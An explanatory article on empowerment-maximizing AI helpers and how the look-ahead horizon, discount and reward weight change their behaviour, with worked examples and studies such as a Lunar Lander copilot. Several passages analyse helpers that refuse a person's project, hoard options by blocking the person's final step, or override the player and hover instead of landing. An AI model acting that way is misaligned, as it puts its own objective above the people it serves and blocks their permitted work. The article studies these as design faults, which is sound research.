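# How far ahead should an empowerment-maximizing helper look? Time horizons and their effects on assistance

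## What an empowerment-maximizing helper is, and its three time settings

An empowerment-maximizing helper is an artificial agent that assists a person by increasing what the person can do, without first working out what the person wants. It maximizes the person's empowerment, which is roughly how many different futures the person's own actions can bring about, measured in bits. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 for a single agent acting on its own behalf. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open, because it prepares them for more situations.

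The number of futures open to a person depends on how far ahead we look. Someone in a locked room can reach only a few square metres in the next minute, but perhaps another continent within the year. Every empowerment measure therefore needs a time horizon, which the designer usually has to set before the helper starts working with the person. A short horizon can make the helper overlook long projects, while a long one can make it protect options that the person means to use up.

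### Why leave goals out

The more familiar kind of helper uses goal inference. It watches what a person does, estimates their goal, and works towards it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) lists two ways this can fail. The helper's model of human behaviour may be wrong, since people do not always act in the roughly rational way the inference assumes, or its list of candidate goals may not include the true one. In the paper's example, a robot operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers B, so the person gets no help. A robot that works on empowerment would try to increase the number of distinct places the person can reach, so it would open both B and C. It would gain nothing by opening A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

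Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, add that people may not know their own goals or may change them, and that a helper which optimizes a slightly wrong estimate can do real damage. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, similarly argue that human goals change and that behaviour alone may not be enough to identify them. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the same approach to language models. Its coding assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the design decisions to the programmer, without trying to guess what the program is for.

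None of this shows that more options will serve a given person. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) make the positive argument in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. Agents with very different final goals tend to want some of the same intermediate things, and the ability to reach many future states is among the most general of these. Supporting that ability is therefore a reasonable default when a helper has no better information. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to help, and it can fail for a person with a particular goal. Du and colleagues also concede that goal inference works better when the list of candidate goals is short and correct. The case for empowerment is strongest where a wrong guess about the goal is likely or harmful.

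### Empowerment as channel capacity

The formal definition comes from information theory, and treats the world as a communication channel. The person sends actions in at one end, and a later state of the world comes out at the other. Empowerment in a state s is the capacity of that channel:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the person's action, S′ is the later state, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the available actions. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. In symbols, I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A), where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits.

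For example, suppose a person controls a lamp with two buttons, "on" and "off". If the buttons always work, the person's choice determines which of two outcomes occurs, and the person has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp. If the buttons aren't connected to the lamp, the person has 0 bits, however often the lamp changes. If the buttons work nine times in ten and do the opposite otherwise, the person has about 0.53 bits. Unreliable control therefore gives less empowerment than reliable control, even when the same outcomes are possible.

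Because empowerment takes the maximum over p(a), it measures what the person could do, regardless of what they actually do. Someone who always leaves the lamp off still has 1 bit of empowerment. A variant called effective empowerment drops the maximum and uses the person's actual behaviour, so the same person scores zero. Myers and colleagues use this variant largely because a helper can observe only what people do, not the better strategies they might have followed.

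In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, the formula reduces to simple counting:

E(s) = log₂ (number of reachable states)

A person who can reach 16 cells of a grid has 4 bits of empowerment, and one who can reach 64 has 6. Each doubling adds one bit, so a drop from two cells to one reduces empowerment by as much as a drop from 64 to 32.

### Counting over n steps

A single action rarely reveals much about a person's situation. One step ahead, as Salge and colleagues point out, someone in a cell whose walls are just out of reach has the same empowerment as someone in an open field. The usual remedy is n-step empowerment, which replaces the single action with a sequence of n actions and looks at the state that follows the last of them:

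Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

With five possible moves per step, there are 5ⁿ sequences of n steps, which is 3,125 for n = 5 and about 244 million for n = 12. Long horizons therefore take so much computation that anyone who uses them has to estimate empowerment by sampling or some other shortcut.

Most work also assumes "open-loop" sequences, in which the person picks all n actions in advance and carries them out without observing the results. This makes no difference in a deterministic world, since a person who knows the world can plan a route to any reachable state beforehand. In a noisy world it understates what people can do, because people correct their course as they go. Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that the difference would be small in most cases and that allowing feedback would require far more computation. That seems fair for a handful of steps,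 but less so for a project of several hundred, in which most of a person's control consists of noticing what went wrong and responding to it.

### Look-ahead, discount and plan length

Researchers in this field use "horizon" for three different quantities, and they often conflate them when arguing about how far ahead a helper should look.

The look-ahead horizon, n, is the number of the person's future steps over which the helper counts options. It is part of the empowerment measure and determines what counts as an option.

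The planning discount, γ, is a factor between 0 and 1 by which the helper shrinks the weight of each later step when it chooses its own actions. It sits outside the measure, in the total that the helper tries to maximize:

Eₙ(s₀) + γEₙ(s₁) + γ²Eₙ(s₂) + …

The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps have a significant weight. This is 10 steps at γ = 0.90 and 20 at γ = 0.95. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of discounted sum as its objective, with effective empowerment inside the sum. In every experiment, the paper counts the person's options over three steps, while the discounted sum runs over the whole episode.

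Plan length is how long the person's own project takes. It isn't in the formula, and the helper may not know it. The designer can choose n and γ but not plan length, which depends on the person.

### A bridge, worked through

In this example, whose numbers are invented, a person lives on one bank of a river and can reach 16 cells. A helper can build a bridge to a larger bank opposite in 12 steps, but during construction, materials clutter the near bank and reduce the person's options to 8 cells. Once the bridge is finished, the person can reach 64 cells. Here n is 20, which is long enough to cover both banks. The helper counts options in the world as it is at each step, so an unfinished bridge adds no options.

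Building costs the person 1 bit per step for 12 steps (from 4 bits down to 3) and then gains 2 bits per step for good (from 4 up to 6). With the discount applied, the two sides are:

Loss: 1 + γ + … + γ¹¹ = (1 − γ¹²)/(1 − γ)

Gain: 2(γ¹² + γ¹³ + …) = 2γ¹²/(1 − γ)

The helper builds if the gain exceeds the loss, which happens when γ¹² > 1/3, or when γ is above about 0.913. At γ = 0.90, γ¹² is 0.28 and building would lower the total by about 1.5 bits, so the helper refuses and the person never crosses the river. At γ = 0.95, γ¹² is 0.54 and building raises the total by about 12.4 bits, so the helper builds and the person can cross.

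The same reasoning applies to any project that takes k steps, lowers empowerment by c bits per step during the work and raises it by g bits per step afterwards. The helper undertakes the project if γᵏ > c/(c + g). Doubling the building time from 12 to 24 steps raises the minimum γ to about 0.955, so a helper with γ = 0.95, which would have undertaken the shorter project, refuses the longer one. For any γ below 1, the helper will refuse some projects of this kind.

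If n = 1 and everything else stays the same, a person in the middle of the near bank can stay put or step to one of four neighbouring cells. That makes five outcomes, or about 2.32 bits, with or without the bridge, because the far bank is more than one step away. Clutter within one step of the person still counts as a loss. As long as the person stays away from the water's edge, the bridge's gain is zero at every step, so the helper has no reason to build it at any γ. Only a person standing where the bridge begins would gain, and only slightly, with five outcomes instead of four.

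Plan length enters when one asks whether the bridge was a good idea. Suppose the person will be gone after 15 steps. Building then means 12 steps at a loss of 1 bit and 3 steps at a gain of 2, a net loss of 6 bits before any discounting, and the person would have to stay for more than 18 steps to come out ahead. The helper at 0.95 builds regardless. Suppose instead that the person wants to plant an orchard on the far bank, which will take 200 steps. The helper at 0.90 refuses a bridge that would have been in use for 188 of them. Both helpers follow their objective correctly, and in both cases the mistake lies in a mismatch between γ and a plan that the helper knows nothing about. (Bits are also a crude stand-in for what people care about. Someone who came to fish from the near bank needs no bridge however long the stay.)

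### The settings in experiments

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes an agent alone in a small world of blocks with a stream of lava across it. The agent acted to increase its own empowerment. It estimated 15-step empowerment from 1,000 random action sequences, but planned only one step ahead, choosing whichever action led to the best next state. It still managed to place a block over the lava and cross. Each stage of the work seems to have raised its empowerment a little, so the 15-step estimate made up for the lack of planning. If the work had first reduced the agent's options, as in the constructed example, a one-step planner could have stayed where it was. According to the paper, such an agent can sit idle when every available action lowers its empowerment, even if a much better state is a few steps away,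 though random sampling errors sometimes get it moving again.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a helper with look-ahead horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discounts of 0.1 and 0.7. On a small grid, a "leader" tries to reach an apple, and the helper maximizes a discounted sum of the leader's "choice", a close relative of empowerment that counts or weighs the states the leader's own behaviour could lead to within n steps. In one layout, a door between the leader and the apple opens only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper went to the switch and stayed there when it had a longer horizon and the higher discount, but did nothing useful with a short horizon and the lower discount. In another layout, the apple lies at the far end of a closed corridor, and the helper only needs to stay out of the way. At the higher discount, it did so with a long horizon, but with a short one it stood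 at the entrance and blocked the leader.

In that last result, raising γ made the help worse because n was too small. A dead-end corridor scores low when empowerment is measured over only a few steps, so a patient helper tries to keep the leader out of it, whether or not it contains an apple. These are tiny, deterministic grids with one leader, so the particular values of n and γ don't carry over to other settings, but they show that raising γ is no substitute for raising n. A larger n was not always better either. When Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du's method on the same layouts, it opened the door only at n = 3 and kept clear of the corridor only at n = 1, so no single horizon worked in both. They suspect that the method's approximation mixes the helper's own empowerment with the leader's.

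Some designs, such as that of Myers and colleagues, use a single γ to set both how far ahead the helper looks for the effects of the person's actions and how heavily it discounts later steps, so a designer who wants a more patient helper also gets a longer look-ahead. Heitzig and Potham use separate discounts for the delay before the person attains a goal and for the helper's own planning.

### Names for the failures

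Myopic help improves the person's options in the next few steps but neglects projects whose benefits come later, as in the example of the missing bridge at n = 1. A larger n can correct this, but once the person can reach every state from every other within n steps, all states get the same score and the measure gives the helper no basis for choosing between them.

A longer horizon does not help when a person wants to reach a state with low empowerment, as people often do. Salge and colleagues warn that an empowerment-maximizing algorithm will not seek out such a state. A closing step is an action that completes something and permanently reduces what the person can do next, such as landing an aircraft or spending one's savings. Option hoarding means that a helper keeps open options the person wants to use up, so it delays the closing step or, at worst, refuses to let the person complete the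 task.

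## One maze measured at different horizons

The effect of the horizon is easiest to see in a maze that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Salge and colleagues map its empowerment at several horizons n. The maze is a 10-by-10 grid with an outer boundary and some internal walls. A single agent can move north, east, south or west, or stay put, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. Moves are deterministic, so n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach in n steps. There is no helper and no goal. The maze and the agent stay the same, so any difference between the maps comes from n.

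### From one step to five

At n = 1, only the walls beside a cell matter, so empowerment takes at most five values across the maze, from 0 bits in a cell walled in on every side to 2.32 bits in a cell with no walls. The resulting map distinguishes corridors from junctions, but it gives a junction in the centre the same score as a similar one in a far corner.

At n = 5, empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from about 11 reachable cells to about 46. Without internal walls, an agent could reach 21 cells in five steps from a corner and 59 from the centre, so the worst-placed cell in the maze has about half the reach of an open corner. Scores now rise from dead ends towards better-connected parts of the maze, so an agent that keeps moving to the highest-scoring neighbouring cell will leave a dead end and head for those parts.

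Those parts also tend to be central. Klyubin and his co-authors found that cells with high empowerment had a short average distance to all the other cells, including those far outside the five-step range. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) conclude that an agent that does not yet know where it will have to go should wait somewhere central, because the expected distance to a randomly chosen goal is lowest there. This is also a good argument for giving a helper a moderate horizon, since a person with an unknown destination is usually better off near the middle. But it assumes that the world is much the same everywhere. Salge and colleagues point out that conditions just outside the range could be completely different, and that nobody had worked out in general when a local count reflects the overall layout.

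### When every cell gets the same score

Salge and colleagues then consider a thought experiment with n = 100. In a connected maze of 100 cells, no two cells are more than 99 steps apart, so the agent can get from any cell to any other. Every cell therefore scores log₂(100), or about 6.64 bits, and the agent can't use the scores to choose its next move. Changing the planning discount doesn't help, because the discounted total is 6.64/(1 − γ) for every route. The scores become equal as soon as n reaches the distance between the two cells farthest apart, which is only 18 steps in a 10 by 10 grid without internal walls.

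A helper can still change the score by altering the maze. With n = 100, permanently sealing off one cell lowers the empowerment of a person who lives there by log₂(100/99), or about 0.014 bits. Building a wall that turns a 3-step walk into a 60-step detour doesn't change the score, because the destination is still within 100 steps. At this horizon, the measure reflects permanent losses but not delays, however inconvenient they are to the person.

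A small numerical example from Jung and colleagues also shows which differences survive. Their world has three states and two actions, with some randomness, and the agent can never leave state 3. They express empowerment as an effective number of outcomes, where 1 means no control:

| Horizon | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.71 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 steps | 2.17 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 steps | 2.02 | 2 | 1 |

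State 2 has the highest empowerment at a horizon of one step and state 1 has the highest at two, so a single extra step of look-ahead would reverse an agent's preference between them. At five steps the two are almost equal, but state 3 is still far behind and would remain so at any horizon. As the horizon n grows, the measure may therefore offer little guidance beyond avoiding traps, and a final step such as landing an aircraft can look like a trap.

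Flat landscapes can also arise at short horizons if the agent's record of the world is too detailed. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses every action it has taken. Any two action sequences then end in different states, even if they lead to the same cell, so five steps give 5 × log₂(5), or 11.6 bits, everywhere. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that knows and can do everything finds no structure in the world to act on. Jung and colleagues describe a related problem in continuous worlds, where they add random noise to the outcome of each action. If the noise is too low, almost every outcome counts as distinct and empowerment is close to its maximum everywhere, but too much noise makes the outcomes hard to tell apart. A horizon that works for one description of a world may therefore fail for another.

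### Options beyond the horizon

If n is too small, the count leaves out things that would matter to the agent if it were closer to them. Salge and colleagues describe an open grid with a box in the middle, again measured at five steps. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment rises near the box, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places and so count as two outcomes. If the box is fixed, empowerment falls nearby, because the box only blocks the agent's way.

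From six or more steps away, however, the agent cannot move the box within five steps, so its score is the same as in an empty grid, which is 61 cells (5.93 bits) if no boundary is near. An agent seven steps away that plans one move ahead has no reason to approach, since the move would not change its score. An agent that planned a longer route could find the higher scores near the box and walk there. A helper cannot rely on planning a longer route, because it counts the person's options from wherever the person is and does not control where the person goes. At best it might push the box closer to the person.

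Jung and colleagues show how sharp the boundary is with a simulated taxi on a 5 by 5 grid, measuring empowerment over three steps. A waiting passenger raises the empowerment of the passenger's cell and of cells up to two steps away, because two moves and a pick-up make three actions. The passenger makes no difference to cells further away. Jung and colleagues use "gateways" for places like this, which give access to states that are otherwise out of reach, and say that empowerment will typically detect them only within the horizon. Many long projects have a gateway, such as an exam that opens a profession, and the person may be years away from it when the helper first measures their empowerment.

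A short horizon can miss an option for reasons other than distance. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026), a research agenda, gives an example in which two actions have an effect only in combination. An agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. It observes 0 at the start and again after the first choice, whatever it chose. After the second choice, it observes the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two choices, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

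The first action has no visible effect, so its one-step empowerment is 0 bits. The second action's one-step empowerment is also 0 bits if the first action was random and the agent does not remember it, because choosing either 0 or 1 then produces a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. But the two actions together fully determine the result. The four possible sequences lead to two outcomes, and the agent can pick either outcome, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit. The one-step values add up to zero at any planning discount.

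A stairwell lamp with a switch on each floor works the same way. Someone flicking one switch can't tell whether the lamp will turn on or off unless they know how the other is set. If they remember setting it, they have full control. Likewise, an agent in Belikov's example that remembered its first action would have 1 bit of control through its second. The first action would still score nothing by itself, so a helper that counted one step at a time would see no value in protecting a person's ability to take it, even though many real projects have preparatory steps like this.

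### Adding several horizons together

One response is to stop looking for a single correct n. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, mapped a deterministic gridworld at 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps, and found that the 32-step map was mostly uniform, for the reason given above. They proposed discounted empowerment, which adds up the values for many horizons and gives the longer ones less weight:

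E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + … + λᴴEₕ₊₁(s), with h = H

The factor λ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and H is the length of an episode (one run of the task). λ resembles the planning discount γ, but it weights the horizons at which the agent counts options from one state, whereas γ weights the states the agent will pass through later.

An invented example shows why the sum avoids the flat landscape. Take a corridor of five cells in which an agent can move left, move right or wait. The table gives the number of cells it can reach:

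| Horizon | End cell | Next cell | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 steps | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 steps | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 steps | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a horizon of one step, the middle cell and its neighbour have equal empowerment, and at four steps all three cells do. Only n = 2 ranks all three, and a designer would have to know the length of the corridor to choose it. With λ = 0.95, the discounted sum over horizons of one to four steps is 6.30 bits for the end cell, 7.57 for the next and 7.88 for the middle. Longer horizons would add the same amount to every cell, so they would not change the order.

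Schneider and colleagues used the measure for pre-training, which means training an agent on a general objective before giving it a specific task. The agent first learned to seek out cells with high empowerment. The researchers then trained it to reach a particular goal cell, and repeated this for every possible goal in the grid. With a basic learning algorithm called REINFORCE, agents pre-trained on empowerment learned faster than agents that started from scratch. The benefit shrank when n was short, and performance also fell when n was too long, so the best n depended on the environment. Discounted empowerment did well without this tuning. The researchers report that results were sensitive to n but "largely insensitive" to λ. However, they fixed λ at 0.95 in all their experiments and show no comparison of different values.

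The corridor suggests a possible explanation. The middle cell ranks first and the end cell last whether λ is 0.5 or 0.95, because no cell has more empowerment than the middle one at any horizon. λ should matter more where one state is better at short horizons and another at longer ones. In the three-state world of Jung and colleagues, summing over horizons of one to five steps puts state 2 about 0.14 bits ahead of state 1 at λ = 0.5, but leaves them almost level at λ = 0.95. Long projects often involve this trade-off, with fewer options at first and more later.

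A bigger obstacle to applying the result to helpers is that Schneider and colleagues trained a single agent to increase its own empowerment, not to assist anyone. Pre-training also tolerates errors in the measure, because the agent later receives a reward for reaching the actual goal and can unlearn whatever the first stage got wrong. An empowerment-maximizing helper gets no such correction. The method removes the need to choose n, but it still needs H. The researchers could use the gridworld's episode length of 32 steps, but a person's life has no episode length to copy. A project that first opens new options after 200 steps would add nothing to a sum that stops at 33.

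### Longer horizons with less computation

A designer who knows that a long horizon is appropriate may still be unable to compute empowerment over it, because there are too many action sequences to check. Impoverished empowerment, which Salge and colleagues credit to Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, reduces the work by building long sequences in stages. The agent examines all sequences of a few steps, keeps a limited number that contribute most to its empowerment, and repeats the process from the end of each one. If several sequences lead to the same state, it keeps only one.

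If it keeps eight sequences at each stage, a number chosen here for illustration, three stages of five steps require 3,125 × (1 + 8 + 64), or about 228,000 sequences, instead of the 30.5 billion in a full 15-step search. Jung and colleagues say that in discrete worlds this kind of pruning can extend the horizon by more than a factor of ten with a similar amount of computation.

Saving computation this way works only if the agent discards the right sequences. In a deterministic world, two sequences that end in neighbouring cells are as good as two that end far apart, so the eight it keeps could all end in one corner. Salge and colleagues explain that a little noise helps, because neighbouring endpoints then overlap and the selection favours sequences that spread out. But the agent still makes its first selection based on the first few steps. It could drop a route that looks unremarkable at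 step 5 but reaches a gateway at step 12, and so make the same mistake with the longer horizon as with the shorter one.

Anthony (2017), in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, later developed soft-horizon empowerment, which combines extensions of the original measure with a way of grouping action sequences into strategies. Two sequences belong to the same strategy if they lead to similar distributions of possible future states. The agent can then evaluate actions as well as states, and keep a set of options with different outcomes. Anthony demonstrated the method in a game based on Pac-Man and in the Gambler's Problem, a standard exercise about how much to bet, and used a box-pushing puzzle to show that it could pick out strategically different actions. In all of this work, the agent acts for itself and has a model of how its world behaves. The methods reduce the computation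 needed for longer horizons, but they do not determine how long a horizon a person needs.

### Who picks n

Researchers have usually picked n themselves, and Jung and colleagues are unusually open about how they did it. They used empowerment to control three simulated systems without specifying a goal. At each moment, the controller took the action that led to the state with the highest n-step empowerment. It balanced a pendulum upright, after swinging it back and forth because the motor was too weak to lift it directly. It also kept a bicycle that falls over without constant correction upright from a wide range of starting positions. The hardest system was the acrobot, a simulated two-part gymnast that hangs from a bar and can apply force only at the hips, and the controller brought it into a handstand.

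The horizon was three steps for the pendulum and the bicycle and five for the acrobot. The researchers write that they "informally determined" the shortest look-ahead that achieved "the desired effect" in each experiment. They say the right horizon also depends on the length of a simulation step and the amount of noise, and that they knew of no better way to set these than trial and error. For the acrobot, they also supplied a special action for balancing in the handstand position, so their knowledge of the behavior they wanted shaped the setup even though the controller had no goal.

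This was reasonable because they wanted to know whether empowerment could produce such behaviour at all, and a short horizon kept the computation manageable. They also argue that balancing is the natural task for these systems, but concede that empowerment would fail if someone wanted the pendulum held at an arbitrary slant.

The procedure is harder to justify for a helper meant to work without knowing the person's goal, because there is no desired effect to check n against. A designer could test the helper on people whose goals are known and adjust n until it was useful to them, but n would then carry some information about those goals. Schneider and colleagues rely less on any one goal because they compare horizons by average performance over every goal cell in the grid. Their procedure still requires a list of possible goals, and in their grid every goal is a walk of similar scale. A person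 may want to cook dinner tonight and finish a degree in four years, and a horizon tuned to one of these plans will be badly wrong for the other.

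## The helper that moved blocks and the copilot that would not land

The maze agents and the pendulum controller increased their own empowerment. Du and colleagues built helpers that increase someone else's, using a method they call Assistance via Empowerment. They believe it was the first method to use empowerment successfully with real people. They tested it on a simulated person hemmed in by blocks and on 20 volunteers trying to land a spacecraft in a video game. The helper did well in both experiments, but it could stop the spacecraft from landing if one setting was too high.

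### The reward and its shortcut

The helper learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its reward at each step has two parts:

R = R_original + c_emp × E_human

R_original covers whatever the designer wants regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the helper's estimate of the person's empowerment, and the weight c_emp determines how much ordinary reward the helper will give up for it. With a weight of 0.1, for example, one extra bit held for ten steps is worth one point of ordinary reward, before discounting. The designer has to choose this weight as well as the look-ahead horizon and the planning discount.

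Exact empowerment takes too long to compute while a person is playing, so the spacecraft experiment used a shortcut. From the current state, the computer simulates several random action sequences of a fixed length and measures the variance of their end states. For example, the variance is 5 if four sequences end at positions −3, −1, 1 and 3 on a line, and 0 if they all end against the same wall. Du and colleagues chose variance because almost every end state is distinct in a continuous world, so counting distinct end states would be meaningless. For a simulated pendulum, the shortcut gave a map similar to the one for true empowerment, with the highest values at the upright position.

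Variance measures how widely outcomes spread, whether or not the person controls them. It stands in for the first term of I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A) and leaves out the second. One reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues imagined a helper that steers a wheelchair. A pedestrian crossing almost always gets the occupant to the other side, while crossing through traffic has many possible outcomes, so a helper that favours high variance might choose the traffic. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their use of variance assumes randomness is about equal everywhere and small compared with the effects of actions.

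### Moving blocks without knowing the goal

In the first experiment, a simulated person tries to walk to a goal cell on a grid. The person cannot move the blocks in the way, but a helper can shift each one to a neighbouring free cell. The helper observes the person and the blocks but not the goal. It estimates empowerment by sampling 1,000 random trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states.

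Du and colleagues compared this helper with an oracle that knew the person's goal and with several helpers that inferred it, updating the probability of each candidate goal after each of the person's moves. The person started either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre with a block on each of the four sides. Each helper had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial counted as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The step counts below are averages over successful trials only.

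| Helper | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
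| Variance shortcut | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference was reliable and fast when it had a short, correct list of candidate goals. When every cell was a candidate, it failed in half of the trials that began in the centre. Its average of 2.27 steps is low only because it excludes those failures. Counting each one as 1,000 steps would raise the average to about 501.

The failures happened when a helper was wrong or unsure about the goal and put a block on top of it. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no new evidence, and both got stuck. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment then would solve the problem, because moving the block gives the person another cell to reach. They therefore suggest combining the two methods. Helpers using the variance shortcut also occasionally blocked the goal, because the shortcut measures empowerment inaccurately.

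Not knowing the goal added about 2.9 steps for the empowerment helper in the centre and 1.1 in the corner, probably because it opens up routes in general before the one the person needs. The oracle can start with the block in the way, while a helper that clears four sides in random order takes 2.5 moves on average to clear any given side. This delay hardly matters on a small grid, but if a person had ten possible projects and the helper needed a week to clear the way for each, the person would wait an average of five and a half weeks for the right one instead of one week.

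A long horizon could make the delay worse. Suppose the helper has cleared the east side, and the goal is two cells to the west. The person can now get there in eight steps by going around the remaining blocks. If the helper looks fewer than eight steps ahead, clearing the west side brings the goal within range, so the helper has a reason to do it. If the horizon is long enough to cover every free cell through the east exit, clearing another side adds nothing to an exact count of reachable cells. A person who planned ahead would take the detour, but the simulated person moved greedily towards the goal and could have remained stuck behind the west block.

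### Twenty people and a lunar lander

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The player fails if the craft crashes, leaves the screen or runs out of time. Most people find the game very hard because the craft moves fast and the controls are crude.

In this version, the player shared the controls with a copilot that could override the player's commands. The copilot was rewarded for landing at the right site but could not see where the site was. It received the craft's position and motion and the player's last 20 commands. Du and colleagues trained one copilot on the landing reward alone and another on the landing reward plus an empowerment bonus, which they estimated from the variance of the craft's final positions in 10 random simulations.

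The first tests paired each copilot with simulated pilots that had various faults. The empowerment bonus helped most with a pilot that took the wrong action 30% of the time, which landed in 11.6% of games alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. With a pilot that tended to repeat its previous action, the two copilots were about equal, landing in 38.4% of games without the bonus and 37.3% with it. With a pilot that did nothing, the bonus raised landings from 5.9% to 9.7%.

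The 20 volunteers practised for 25 games and then played 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The researchers varied which copilot came first, to separate the copilot's effect from the player's practice. The average success rate was 17% with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

The improvement came mainly from stability. On their project page, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues show the empowerment copilot slowing the craft so that the player has more control, while the ordinary copilot lets it build up speed and sometimes steers it into a crash. Participants said the empowerment copilot made the craft steadier but reduced their control over the side thrusters. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 6.4 for making parts of the task easier, compared with 5.55 for the ordinary copilot. They also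 reported more control over the craft (4.7 compared with 3.6), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

These results support the variance shortcut in one game more than they support empowerment in general. They also do not isolate the effect of helping without inferring goals. A reviewer of Du and colleagues noted that a copilot with a landing reward and a record of the player's commands can try to infer where the player is heading, which makes the method a mixture of empowerment and goal inference. Another reviewer doubted that the copilots learned much from individual players in 50 games, since both copilots had already trained for 500 games with a simulated player. Lunar Lander also has only six possible actions, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* identifies scaling to more complex worlds as the major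 limitation of earlier work on this kind of assistance.

### Hovering instead of landing

Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best with the simulated pilots. A higher weight generally made the copilot favor stability more. If the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

Landing closes off options, since a craft on the ground can no longer go anywhere. One reviewer noted that under the variance shortcut, the bonus shrinks as the craft nears the landing site, because more of the random simulations end there and the variance falls. The landing reward has to outweigh that loss, which is why the researchers kept it in the objective. In their reply to the reviewers, they accepted that a copilot that maximized only empowerment could prevent landing altogether. They gave reaching a goal inside a tunnel as another case in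 which the person must lose empowerment to succeed.

A longer horizon has different effects in these two cases. Someone in a tunnel has few options over the next few steps but can still walk out, so being in the tunnel looks less bad once the horizon is long enough to include the world outside. If a landed craft can never take off again, it has zero empowerment at every horizon. A hovering craft's empowerment keeps rising as the horizon gets longer, so landing looks worse the further ahead the copilot looks.

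Du and colleagues varied the weight but reported no comparison of horizons, so their experiment does not show that a longer look-ahead causes hovering. Whether hovering is more than a tuning fault is also in dispute. A simple model can show how the horizon could have the same effect as the weight.

### A landing model

In this constructed model, a craft hovers above an endless line. At each step, it can move one place left or right, stay where it is, or land. Landing is permanent, and all landings count as the same state. In n steps, a hovering craft can reach 2n + 1 positions in the air, plus the ground, for a total of 2n + 2 states. A landed craft has only one reachable state, so the person's empowerment is log₂(2n + 2) bits while the craft hovers and 0 bits after it lands.

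The helper receives c times this empowerment at every step, with planning discount γ, and a single reward R when the craft lands. If it hovers forever, its discounted total is:

V = c × log₂(2n + 2) / (1 − γ)

If it lands immediately, the total is R. It could also hover for t steps and then land, which gives:

V × (1 − γᵗ) + γᵗR = V + γᵗ(R − V)

When R is greater than V, this total is highest at t = 0, so the helper lands at once. When R is less than V, the total keeps rising as t grows, so the helper never lands.

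With c = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and a landing reward of 50, the result depends entirely on n:

| Look-ahead horizon | States within reach | Empowerment | Value of hovering forever | Does it land? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 | 2 bits | 20 | Yes |
| 7 steps | 16 | 4 bits | 40 | Yes |
| 15 steps | 32 | 5 bits | 50 | Either choice is equal |
| 31 steps | 64 | 6 bits | 60 | Never |
| 127 steps | 256 | 8 bits | 80 | Never |

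The craft, the landing reward and the person are the same in every row. The person may be trying to land the whole time, but the formula doesn't represent that wish. If a designer tested the helper at n = 7, where it lands, and then extended its look-ahead to 31, perhaps to make it more useful for long projects, the helper would never land.

The designer could correct this by lowering the weight c. Going from 7 to 31 steps has the same effect as raising c from 0.1 to 0.15, and at n = 31 the helper lands again if c is below about 0.083. But the right weight depends on the landing reward, which has to come from R_original. A helper that has no information about the person's goal would have no landing reward, and in this model it would hover at every n and every positive c.

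The planning discount has a stronger effect than the horizon. Roughly doubling n adds one bit, which raises the value of hovering by 10 points in this example. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles that value, from 40 to 80 at n = 7, so a helper that previously landed would hover. In the earlier example, a higher γ made the helper more willing to build the bridge, because the person's options increased after the work was finished. Here it makes the helper give more weight to the options that landing would remove.

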